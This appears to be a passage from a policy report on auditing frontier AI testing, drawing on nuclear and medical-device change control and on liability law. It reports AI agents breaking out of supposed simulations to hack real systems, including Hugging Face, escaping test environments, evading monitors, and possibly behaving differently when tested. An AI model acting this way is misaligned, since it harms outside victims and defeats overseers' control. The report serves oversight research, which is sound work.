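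Even full access is of limited use to a small team. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and expects them to spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks, but those examiners work in bigger teams and follow procedures established over decades.

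### Hacking tests that reached real systems

In mid-2026 several developers discovered that their own hacking tests had gone wrong. The practice network in such a test should be isolated from the outside world. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which it had told Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The models broke into real systems, and one also uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

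In its own assessment, published in September, Anthropic blamed the models as well as the set-up. It concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

The public learned of these cases only after OpenAI's agents had breached Hugging Face in July. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a subsequent "wave of admissions", including one about an attack on an Australian government website. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had also confirmed that their models had broken into systems during tests. British government testers reported a separate case involving a Claude model. The developers deserve some credit for these admissions, but it is worrying that they came after another company's accident had made news.

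An ordinary audit could easily have missed the mistake, because finding it required checking what the models were actually connected to. The developer had run the planned tests and had results, so an auditor who compared the plan with the results might have passed both. A back-check on the same set-up would have made things worse, because the inspector would have attacked the same real systems again.

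These mistakes also had victims outside the company, who might notice an intrusion. A biology test that wrongly graded dangerous answers as harmless would hurt nobody at the time, so no outsider would have a reason to complain. The hacking incidents therefore give little idea of how many other tests are faulty.

The outside inquiry into the Hugging Face breach shows how hard it is to reconstruct what happened. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit had six days on site. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, said that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. (The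 magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI.)

METR had more success with a narrower question. Two researchers, one from METR and one from the non-profit Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents. METR reported in October that the pair had found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all such runs for its most capable models. This is good evidence that capable outsiders can find problems a developer has missed, at least when the developer invites them in and gives them deep access.

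### Who pays the checker

Those researchers had no licence or fee at stake. Under the licensing schemes proposed by Hadfield and Clark and in the FRONTIER Act, developers would choose and pay their own verifiers. Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* compares this arrangement to that of the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis.

Banks bundled loans and paid a credit rating agency to rate them. If one agency refused to give a bundle the top rating, the bank could take it to a competitor. The government had certified the agencies, but a strict agency still lost business at once. The penalties for lax ratings came years later and never threatened an agency's survival. Scholl expects AI verifiers to apply the minimum rules that government sets and to compete on speed and price.

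Scholl also doubts that customers would demand strict verification. A person buying a building wants a strict fire code because they could be hurt in a fire, but a company buying an AI model might prefer a developer with a lenient verifier, since much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

Some evaluators are already cautious. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind the state's two new laws on AI evaluators, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators were saying to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". This worry is about access as much as money. METR takes no payment for its assessments but receives model access and computing credits from companies, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. Transluce also takes no fee from OpenAI. A developer could still punish either organisation by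 refusing its next request for access.

Central funding would mean that developers no longer pay their evaluators directly. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a shared pool, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea. The federation's *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), which she co-wrote, proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from industry and decide who audits whom. However, its fees would be opt-in, whereas the Gujarat plants could not opt out of their new scheme. Developers that expected a bad report would have the strongest reason not to take part.

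The proposal also warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence. A clearinghouse under direct government oversight might face the same influence, and an administration could try to help or hurt a particular company by steering the choice of auditor. Assigning auditors at random from a published list would make that harder.

Scholl objects to random assignment for a different reason. Supporters of licensed verifiers expect competition to produce better tests, but a verifier gains little by improving if a lottery hands out the work. Auditors in Gujarat could not compete for clients but could earn more by being accurate, which suggests a partial answer. A clearinghouse could give bonuses, or more assignments, to verifiers whose findings hold up in back-checks.

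That would work best for factual questions, such as whether a developer ran a test and reported the score correctly. An adequacy assessment has no comparable right answer. If two verifiers disagree about whether a model's risk is acceptable, a clearinghouse may have no reliable standard for judging them. Paying verifiers to agree with each other would be dangerous, since they could all earn bonuses by making the same mistake.

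Accreditation alone would probably do little, since every auditor in Gujarat's old system held a certificate. But Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commercial auditor's commentary, makes the fair point that rules for auditors protect careful audit firms from being undercut by careless ones. Accreditation could provide that protection if officials rechecked audits and withdrew certificates from firms that failed.

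Liability would make a verifier pay for bad work, but the penalty would have to be large to deter leniency. Suppose a verifier keeps a client worth $5 million a year by being lenient, and faces a 1% chance each year of being penalised for it. Leniency would be profitable on average unless the penalty was at least $500 million, which a small firm could not pay. Scholl notes that the accountants of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of only $745,000.

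More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators have signed a letter asking developers to admit several evaluation groups and give each the same access as the company's own safety staff. An evaluator who expected others to examine the same model would take a bigger risk by leaving out an awkward finding. If the law guaranteed that access, a developer could no longer threaten to withdraw it. That threat is the closest thing in AI to a Gujarat plant's power to dismiss its auditor.

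The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than the public.

### What nobody has measured

Researchers in Gujarat had independent readings from the same plants, so they could prove that auditors were misreporting. No comparable figures exist for AI. Outsiders don't know what share of developers' published test results are wrong, or how often two competent teams would reach the same conclusion about one model. There is also no good evidence on whether an evaluator writes a milder report when the developer pays the fee or controls the evaluator's future access.

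Researchers can't repeat the Gujarat experiment company by company because there are far too few frontier developers. But each developer produces many test results, and researchers could sample those instead. If the major developers kept every tested version of their models, an independent team could repeat 300 published results and estimate the error rate. The team would also need the original prompts, software and scoring rules, some of which developers would have to share in confidence.

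Knowing how much access an evaluator needs would be just as useful. A developer could give one team employee-level access and another limited access, have both investigate the same question about the same model, and count the problems that only the first team found. METR's work at Anthropic and OpenAI is a little like this comparison because one organisation will work under two sets of terms, but the companies and their models also differ. If METR found more problems at Anthropic, nobody could tell whether that was because it had better access or because Anthropic had more problems.

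Evaluators could also record what happens after they report. Researchers in Gujarat went back to measure pollution, whereas a published AI assessment may end with a list of recommendations. By following up six months later, evaluators could find out which faults the developer had fixed and whether it had changed a release decision. OpenAI widened its monitoring after METR's October report, which is encouraging, but one case can't show how often developers respond.

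## Keeping a programme auditable

Auditors tend to arrive after the tests are over. By then the developer may have replaced the model, rewritten the test and reassigned the staff who ran it. Even an auditor with full access and no financial ties to the developer can check only what the developer settled before the tests and kept afterwards.

The American nuclear industry has dealt with this problem for twenty years. Its regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), used to fix how often plants tested their safety equipment. It now lets plants change most of those intervals using a method it approved in advance. Those intervals moved from a fixed rule to a controlled programme, while the rest of the testing requirement remained a fixed rule.

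### What left the licence and what stayed

Every US reactor licence contains legally binding technical specifications, which include a long list of tests and checks. Nguyen and Kitzmiller (2016), in *Technical Specification Surveillance Requirement Frequency Improvements in Nuclear Power Plants*, give examples ranging from checking the level of a water tank every 12 hours to checking every ten years that spray nozzles are clear. Most of the intervals came from engineering judgement, experience and manufacturers' advice. A plant that wanted a different interval had to ask the NRC to amend its licence.

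In 2006 the NRC let the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania move its intervals into a Surveillance Frequency Control Program, which the plant runs. In July 2009 it offered all plants a standard version of the same amendment, TSTF-425. Joining the programme lets a plant change its intervals later but does not itself change any of them.

The tests themselves stayed in the licence, and so did the limits that equipment must meet to pass. The NRC's *Notice of Availability of Technical Specification Improvement To Relocate Surveillance Frequencies* (2009) also kept four kinds of timing out of the plants' hands:

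- intervals that another approved programme already controls, such as the one for leaks from the containment building
- checks that follow an event, such as each full withdrawal of a control rod
- one-off checks with a deadline after an event, such as within 24 hours of reaching 95% power
- timing that depends on the condition of the equipment, such as the age of a battery

The industry group that drafted the amendment wanted plants to control the extra tests of ageing batteries too. The NRC refused because the approved method did not cover battery condition.

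The method is set out in NEI 04-10, a document written by the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), an industry body. The NRC approved the current revision in September 2007. Each licence in the programme cites the document by revision number and date, according to the NRC's *Risk Management Technical Specifications Initiative 5b, Surveillance Frequency Control Program* (2011). A plant can therefore change an interval on its own authority, but not the method it uses to do so.

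### One change, from two months to six

A reactor trip breaker connects power to the machinery that holds up the control rods. When the breaker opens, the rods fall into the core and shut the reactor down. Nguyen and Kitzmiller, who work for the reactor maker Westinghouse, describe a proposal to test these breakers every six months instead of every two months. Their calculation uses a model of a representative plant and leaves out fires, earthquakes and shutdown periods, which the operator of a real plant would have to consider.

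Under NEI's *Risk-Informed Method for Control of Surveillance Frequencies* (2007), staff first check whether the plant has ever promised the NRC to keep the existing test interval. They also collect the equipment's test history, experience at other plants, the manufacturer's advice and the intervals in industry codes. They ask whether the test helps maintain the equipment, for instance by rubbing oxide off electrical contacts. A plant would normally lengthen an interval by one step, such as from monthly to quarterly, and would have to consider phasing in a larger increase.

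The plant then uses its risk model, which traces the combinations of equipment failure and human error that could cause an accident and estimates how often each would occur. A breaker on standby can fail without anyone noticing until the next test. If breakers fail at a rate λ and the plant tests them every T months, the chance that a breaker is already broken when the plant needs it is about:

**λ × T ÷ 2**

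The formula divides by 2 because a fault lasts, on average, half an interval before a test reveals it. Testing every six months instead of every two triples T, so it triples the chance of a hidden fault. The analyst must also raise the estimated chance that several breakers fail together from the same cause. Some failures come from operating a breaker rather than from time passing between tests, and testing less often doesn't make those more likely. But unless the plant has evidence to separate the two kinds, it must treat every failure as the kind that becomes more likely over time.

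The plant's operator compares the result with limits for damage to the reactor core and for a large release of radioactivity before people nearby can evacuate. The figures below are the extra accidents expected per million years of running one reactor.

| | Core damage | Large early release |
|---|---|---|
| **Limit for one change** | 1 | 0.1 |
| **Breaker change** | 0.4 | 0.01 |
| **Breaker change, with failure rates tripled** | 1.8 | 0.04 |
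| **Limit for all changes together** | 10 | 1 |

The main estimate puts the change well within both limits. The method then requires the analyst to triple the failure rates, in case the data were too optimistic, and this raises the core damage figure to 1.8. Nguyen and Kitzmiller call this "slightly higher" than the limit, although it is 80% higher. They still considered the change acceptable, citing safety margins, experience elsewhere and the conditions in which the breakers operate. The method allows the result with tripled rates to exceed the limit as long as the main estimate is within it and the plant gives its reasons.

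A panel at the plant, made up of the experts who already oversee maintenance, a test coordinator and an equipment specialist, makes the decision. NEI's document calls the panel "independent" in some places and "integrated" in others. "Integrated" is more accurate, because the members listed in the sample form are the plant's own managers and engineers. The Boeing staff who acted for the aviation regulator also lacked independence, but the nuclear panel works with numerical limits that it did not choose.

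Staff record the case on a form, and NEI supplies a sample. The form covers the old and new intervals, the test history, each part of the risk calculation, the panel's discussion, who attended and how they dealt with objections. If the plant can't justify a change, it must also record why.

Many small changes could add up to a large one, so the plant also compares its original model with one that includes every change so far. Twenty-five changes the size of the breaker example would use up roughly the whole allowance for core damage. If the risk model doesn't include a piece of equipment, the plant can either argue in words that the effect of a change is negligible, or make a deliberately pessimistic estimate and show that it is below a tenth of the usual limit. The running total leaves out changes approved in either way. Fourteen changes, each just under that lower limit, would add about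 1.4 expected core damage events per million years, a seventh of the allowance, without appearing in the total. That is tolerable if the estimates really are pessimistic.

After lengthening a test interval, the plant watches for signs that the equipment is getting worse. Good breakers and valves fail too rarely for a count of failures over a few months to be useful, so NEI recommends measuring things that drift before a failure, such as how long a valve takes to open. If the equipment fails a test, the plant must find out whether the longer interval contributed, and if it did, the panel must restore the old one. To lengthen the same interval again, the plant needs at least three passes in a row if the interval is six months or less, and at least two if it is longer.

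### How plants used the programme

Callaway, a plant in Missouri, got approval to join in July 2011 but had extended only two intervals, both modestly, by December 2017. In 2014 it moved a weekly inspection of large batteries to monthly, and in 2016 it lengthened the interval between tests of devices that trigger a shutdown. Li and Billings (2018), in *Surveillance Frequency Control Program Implementing Insights*, report that the plant approved a third change in August 2018. They blame the slow pace on ordinary management problems. Information was scattered across departments, and the risk analysts had to run the programme as well as do the calculations. A manager from operations later took charge, which helped.

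The third change involved a large test of the systems that respond to an accident. A 2012 draft estimated the extra core damage at 0.75 per million years. Engineers then split the test into smaller ones, which removed some functions from the change, and by 2018 the estimate had fallen to 0.41. The estimate for large early releases fell by 96%. These reductions are legitimate if the plant still tests the removed functions as often as before. They also show how much the estimates depend on which functions the analyst includes in the change, and an auditor can judge that choice only if the plant keeps both versions of the analysis.

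Other plants moved faster. By 2018, more than 80% of operating US plants had joined and together had made over 270 changes, according to NEI's *NRC Grants Plants Flexibility in Maintenance Checks*. Byron, in Illinois, had made 14.

Byron's changes also led to a dispute over how far the new freedom went. In June 2017 NRC inspectors recorded a violation, and the two sides disagreed about whether each change also needed a review under an older rule, which governs what a plant may alter without the NRC's permission. The regional office upheld the violation that December. In April 2018 the NRC accepted an appeal, partly because the first inspection report had not fully explained the basis for the violation (NRC, 2018), and it withdrew the violation in July. A regulator and an experienced operator had needed more than a year to settle which change procedure applied, and a clearer rule could have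 prevented the dispute.

The NRC still oversees plants that set their own test intervals, so NEI overstates the outcome when it says they can do so "without being subject to NRC oversight". Under the NRC's *Testing and Maintenance of Equipment Important to Risk* (2026), in effect since July, inspectors examine at least 30 to 35 tests a year at most sites. The procedure suggests including some tests whose intervals the plant has changed. For those, the inspector checks that the plant followed the steps, met the limits, used the panel and is monitoring the equipment. According to a 2015 procedure, such reviews would take inspectors longer than ordinary ones.

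Under the current procedure, inspectors mainly audit compliance and are not required to review the plant's risk analysis in depth. The NRC judged adequacy earlier, when it approved the method and reviewed evidence about the quality of each plant's risk model. This division saves a great deal of work, but an error in a later calculation could pass inspection if the form looked complete.

The inspection record is reassuring, but it can't show whether the programme made plants safer or more dangerous. An NRC review of its inspections of equipment tests found nothing above "green", the lowest of its four levels of significance, and a clear fall in the number of findings. But the review covered all such tests, including the many whose intervals had never changed.

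### Approving changes to medical software in advance

Medical software is closer to AI models because the product itself keeps changing. A company that sells software to spot strokes on brain scans may want to retrain it when hospitals buy new scanners. Ordinarily, a company must submit a new application to the FDA before making a significant change to a device. In December 2022, three months after the FDA ended its Pre-Cert pilot, Congress gave the agency explicit authority to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The company can then make the changes described in the plan without applying again.

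The FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices, finalised in December 2024, divides a plan into three parts. The company describes the changes it expects to make, sets out how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. The testing protocol covers the data, the retraining, the performance measures and their pass marks, and how the company will release the update.

For the stroke software, a plan might require the company to test each retrained version on 1,000 scans never used for training. The company could release a version only if it found at least 92% of the strokes and raised false alarms on no more than 10% of healthy scans (the numbers are invented). If a version found 91%, the company would record the failure and keep selling the old one. To make the software detect tumours as well, the company would have to return to the FDA, because the plan covered only strokes.

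A predetermined plan is attractive for AI because the regulator accepts the test and the pass mark before anybody knows the result. Under SB 53, by contrast, a developer can change its framework first and explain the change later. But a predetermined plan works only if the company can foresee its changes. The maker of a stroke detector usually can, while the developer of a general-purpose model may find out what a new version can do only after training it.

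### What an auditor needs

Seven features seem to make such programmes auditable: a fixed method, thresholds set before the results are known, versioned protocols, records made as the work happens, change control, failures kept on record, and reproducible runs. This list and its application to AI below are inferred from the nuclear and medical programmes. Neither the NRC nor the FDA has proposed this list for frontier AI.

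The developer must not be able to change the method, just as plants cannot change NEI 04-10. A developer that could rewrite both a test and the rules for rewriting tests could justify almost any change. Thresholds have to be set before results are known for a similar reason. The breaker's 1.8 was clearly over the limit because the limit had already been set. If Westinghouse's analysts had picked a limit after seeing that number, they could have picked 2.

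An auditor also has to know which version of a test produced each score. When a gauge at a nuclear plant fails its calibration check, NRC inspectors look at whether the plant has reviewed every test that used the gauge. An AI developer that finds a fault in its grading software should likewise review every run the faulty version graded, so it needs a record of which version graded each run.

Those records need to be made at the time of the test. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026), an opinion piece about the FRONTIER Act, argues that oversight begins too late without such records and truly independent verification. If an auditor asks a year later why a team stopped elicitation after four days, the team may misremember, so a note written on the fourth day is much better evidence than the team's recollection.

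Change control is a set procedure for proposing, justifying, approving and recording a change to a test or its schedule. The nuclear version also keeps a running total of the effects of successive changes, because each change can look harmless on its own. It requires the panel to restore the old test interval if the new one causes problems.

Records of failures are the easiest to lose, because nobody needs them to release a product. A developer that runs a test five times and files only the lowest score can report a result several points below the true figure without falsifying anything. The auditor therefore needs records of abandoned runs and rejected changes as well as successful ones.

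Finally, someone else must be able to repeat the run with the same model, prompts, tools and grading software. The developer must also test the model as people will use it. NRC inspectors look for "preconditioning", in which staff adjust equipment before a test and so hide its original condition. A developer could do the same by testing a version with more refusal training or fewer tools than the one customers will get.

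### Replacing a worn-out AI test

Suppose a developer gives each new model 200 hacking tasks. Its programme requires extra safeguards before release if the model solves 50% or more. The latest model solves 116 tasks, or 58%. The developer then discovers that solutions to 60 of the tasks have appeared online, so the model may have memorised them. It writes 200 new tasks, on which the model scores 41%. It now wants to adopt the new test, keep the 50% threshold and release the model without the safeguards. (The developer and all its numbers are invented.)

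The developer has a good reason to replace the test and a strong motive to do it now. An auditor who has the old results can start to separate the reason from the motive. The model solved 40 of the 60 leaked tasks, or 67%, and 76 of the other 140, or 54%. The leak probably inflated the overall score by about four points, but the model is still over the threshold when the leaked tasks are excluded.

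The auditor also has to know whether the new tasks are harder, so the developer runs both tests on three older models that it trained before the leak.

| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 20% | 14% |
| **Model B** | 35% | 26% |
| **Model C** | 50% | 38% |
| **Latest model** | 58% | 41% |

Model C scored 50% on the old test and 38% on the new one, so the equivalent threshold is 38%. The latest model is still above it. If the older models' pattern continued, a score of 50% on the new test would correspond to about 65% on the old one. By keeping the threshold at 50%, the developer would have loosened its rule by about 15 percentage points.

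With 200 independent tasks, chance can move a score of 41% by about 7 points either way, so a gap of 3 points is weak evidence by itself. The programme should already contain a rule for close results. A cautious rule would require the safeguards unless the top of the score's margin of error fell below the threshold, which here means a score of about 31% or less. This would serve a similar purpose to tripling the breakers' failure rates, except that the developer couldn't avoid the result by arguing.

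To let an auditor check all this, the developer's file would have to hold the following.

| Part | What the file holds |
|---|---|
| **Fixed method** | The procedure for replacing a test, in the version that the overseer approved |
| **Thresholds set before results** | The 50% threshold, the rule for converting it to a new test and the rule for close results, all dated before the first run on the new tasks |
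| **Versioned protocols** | Both sets of tasks, with the prompts, tools, time limits and grading software, and a digital fingerprint of each version |
| **Records made at the time** | Automatically dated logs, full transcripts, the hours spent on elicitation and evidence of when each solution appeared online |
| **Change control** | The proposal and its reasons, results for all four models, the names of those who approved or objected, earlier changes to the test, and the conditions for going back |
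| **Kept failures** | Abandoned runs, earlier drafts of the new test with their scores, and every discarded task with the reason for dropping it |
| **Reproducible runs** | Stored copies of the four models as tested, and instructions for repeating each run |

The auditor should look closely at the discarded tasks. The developer could have written 400 tasks, tried them all on the latest model and kept mostly those that it failed. The latest model's score would then drop by more than the older models' scores, and the drop would look like the effect of removing leaked answers. An auditor who saw only the final 200 tasks could not detect this selection. The file would also be a useful collection of hacking problems, so the auditor should probably read the sensitive parts on the developer's premises.

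AI developers also need an equivalent of the running total that nuclear plants keep. If each replacement test loosened the threshold by 3 points, five replacements would loosen it by 15, even though no single change would look serious. The developer should therefore keep its oldest reference models and compare each new test with the original one, as a nuclear plant compares its risk with the starting point.

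Even a perfect file would lack the central number in the nuclear method, an estimate of the yearly chance of a catastrophe. Nuclear engineers broadly agree on how a failed breaker could lead to a damaged core, and they have long records of how often breakers fail. There is no agreed way to convert a score of 41% on hacking tasks into a yearly chance of a catastrophic cyber-attack. Unlike a breaker, an AI system may also recognise a test and behave differently. An overseer could therefore judge whether the new test is as strict as the old one, but not whether the old one was strict enough. If the 50% threshold was too lax from the start, good change control would preserve the mistake, and only an adequacy assessment could catch it.

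Approval can also be too slow. Callaway's third change took six years to go from draft to approval, while SWE-Bench Pro went from recommended to discredited in under five months. For routine replacements, an overseer could follow the FDA's approach and approve in advance a procedure for writing new tasks, comparing them with the old ones on older models, and converting the threshold. The developer could then replace leaked tasks within days, and would need fresh approval only to change the procedure or the level of ability that triggers safeguards. The old test and its threshold would stay in force until the developer had finished the comparison.

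## Who answers when testing fails

Good records can show who set a threshold too low, but the law determines whether anyone is held liable for the mistake. Under a fixed rule, a developer that ran the official test properly has done what the state required. If its model later helps someone attack a power grid, the developer can cite the passing result in its defence. The officials who chose a bad test might have to explain themselves to legislators, but American law largely protects the federal government from lawsuits over policy choices, so the victims might receive no compensation from the developer or the government.

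A company that passes a required safety test may still be liable if its product causes harm. American courts usually treat compliance with a safety regulation as evidence that a company was careful, but a jury can decide that a careful company would have done more.

Under a programme, the developer answers for a plan it wrote, so it can't blame the regulator for choosing the wrong test. But it can write an undemanding plan, or loosen a demanding one later.

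### Commitments that changed

OpenAI revised its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. It stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk and said it would address persuasion through usage policies and other rules. The company wanted the framework to focus on severe, measurable and hard-to-reverse risks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that the company had also narrowed its commitment to test fine-tuned versions of its models without listing this among its changes.

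The same revision allowed OpenAI to lower its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would publicly announce any adjustment.

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework that September. Two leading developers had considered similar hazards within six months and made opposite decisions about whether to track them. Both decisions were legitimate because each company was writing its own plan.

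Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026, when the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped its unilateral commitment to pause training if it could not put the required safeguards in place. The company argued that the world could become less safe if it stopped while less careful developers carried on. It also said that tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. It replaced the commitment with a public roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports.

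These reasons may well be sincere, and the one about competitors is hard to dismiss. It is also a good argument for a common legal minimum, because a developer has less to lose by keeping its promises when its rivals are bound by the same law. SB 53 had been in force for almost two months when Anthropic changed its policy, but it does not set that minimum.

A developer can also dispute what its framework means. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI's framework required special safeguards against deception and sabotage for models with high cybersecurity risk. The model had reached that level, and the Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place. OpenAI replied that it needed them only when a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy.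 It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report released with the model.

OpenAI may be right about what it originally meant, but its explanation is weak evidence because the company gave it when releasing the product and already knew which reading would allow the release. There appears to be no public record of a penalty over the release.

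### Who can punish what

The three state laws and the EU's AI Act differ greatly in what they count as a breach and how much it can cost.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Enforcer** | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |
| **Main breaches** | Missing reports, false statements, failing to follow the company's own framework | Much the same | Much the same, plus failing to get an audit | Failing the Act's duties on testing and risk, or refusing documents or access |
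| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | The same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **Maximum as a share of $500 million revenue** | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3% or slightly more |
| **Start of enforcement** | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | August 2026 |

The kinds of breach that can be punished matter as much as the size of the penalties. A state attorney general can punish a developer mostly for breaking its own framework or misleading people about it. The Commission can also fine a developer whose testing falls short of the Act, even if the developer followed its framework. Beyond fines, it can order the developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

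Illinois's audits should help its attorney general find breaches, but DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that the law gives no state body an explicit right to see the unredacted reports. The developer chooses the redactions, within limits, and sends the state the redacted version. It must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years, so investigators could try to obtain it later.

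According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, and private citizens cannot sue under it. A breach may go unpunished if the attorney general is too busy or unwilling to act.

### Whether the penalties would deter

Illinois's maximum penalty for a repeat violation is $3 million. For a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, the level at which the law's main duties begin, that is 0.6% of revenue, or a little over two days' sales. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion would take in $3 million in about 80 minutes. The EU's maximum penalty for the same company would be $600 million.

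A company that cares only about money will break a rule when the gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If finishing a test properly would delay a release by two weeks and cost the developer $5 million in profit, and the chance of punishment is 25%, the penalty would have to exceed $20 million to make skipping the test unprofitable on average. Illinois's maximum wouldn't be enough even if punishment were certain. At a 25% chance, the EU's maximum wouldn't be enough for a company with $500 million of revenue, but it would be for a much larger company that stood to lose the same $5 million in profit.

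The state laws are stronger than this calculation suggests. One bad release might involve several violations, such as a skipped test, a false summary and a missing incident report. A finding against the developer could also help injured people sue it, and might frighten customers. If a company worth $1 trillion lost 0.1% of its value on the news, its shareholders would lose $1 billion. For the largest developers, the state laws probably deter more through publicity than through fines, so it matters a good deal whether anyone finds out about a violation.

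### California's case against OpenAI

California's SB 53 did very little when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state officials said the attack fell below the law's reporting threshold. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Newsom should have signed his earlier, stronger bill. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the EU's law would have applied, though it might not cover the next such incident.

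State attorneys general turned to other laws. In August, 15 states demanded more information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California then issued subpoenas, and it sued on 16 November. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53.

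The complaint accuses OpenAI of telling the public that it tested dangerous models under strict control while failing to follow its own internal policies. It alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped the test environment. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the company had made 27 such incidents public by then, and adds that the larger figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. In one alleged episode in September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, its systems detected an escape within minutes, but the training run continued for two more hours.

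No court has ruled on any of this. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem every major laboratory had found (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He said OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

California wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the alleged conduct. It is also seeking $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000, but courts can count differently when the violation is a misleading statement. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, based on a count of individual deceptive marketing messages. An AI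 developer could therefore owe far more under an old consumer law than under SB 53.

The dispute over evidence may matter more for testing rules than the amount. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the subpoenas mostly with public material, blog posts and redacted messages. If so, an attorney general with compulsory powers still could not get a full list of incidents four months after the attack. A routine right of inspection would have given the state a chance to see the records earlier, without first suspecting a particular breach.

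In a separate case about ChatGPT's effects on users, the Florida Attorney General is pursuing OpenAI and seeks to hold Sam Altman personally liable. The state has also asked a court to stop OpenAI's frontier work unless a third party oversees it, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. If the court agreed, it would impose an oversight requirement that no legislature had written.

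### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Trump had told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".) It commits companies that train and deploy frontier models to four layers of control, which Infosecurity Magazine sets out:

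1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The controls cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and models that hack into systems unexpectedly.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that problems are fixed.

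The accord is a controlled programme without a public overseer. Trump called it "morally binding", but the National Law Review notes that it has no legal force, sets no penalties and puts no agency in charge. The accord sets no qualifications for auditors and does not specify what they must test, and companies need not publish the results. A company could hire a friendly auditor, receive a bad report, do nothing and still tell the public that it had passed through all four layers.

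The document originally had no deadlines. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls. According to the White House wording quoted in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, they "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same date. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

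The companies must therefore hire auditors a month before they must finalize the minimum standards for the controls those auditors will assess. That could work if the auditors help improve the standards. But a board committee that meets in January could have little to review except a contract and a plan.

Even so, the accord could have some legal effect. If a signatory wrote its promises into the framework it publishes under SB 53, California could penalise it for breaking them. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a company that falsely announced a clean audit would risk legal action. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the task force that Trump created to follow up the accord.

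Meta signed the accord after declining to sign the EU's stricter Code, while Amazon and Microsoft signed the Code but not the accord. A voluntary scheme can attract firms by requiring less of them, but neither scheme covers every company.

It says that turning the steps into law may eventually make sense. Scott Kupor, another vice chair of the task force, has suggested that auditors report to boards while government can still check compliance and take enforcement action, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. The task force has 120 days to report to Trump. Its charter reportedly asks whether laboratories should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches and hacking incidents, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

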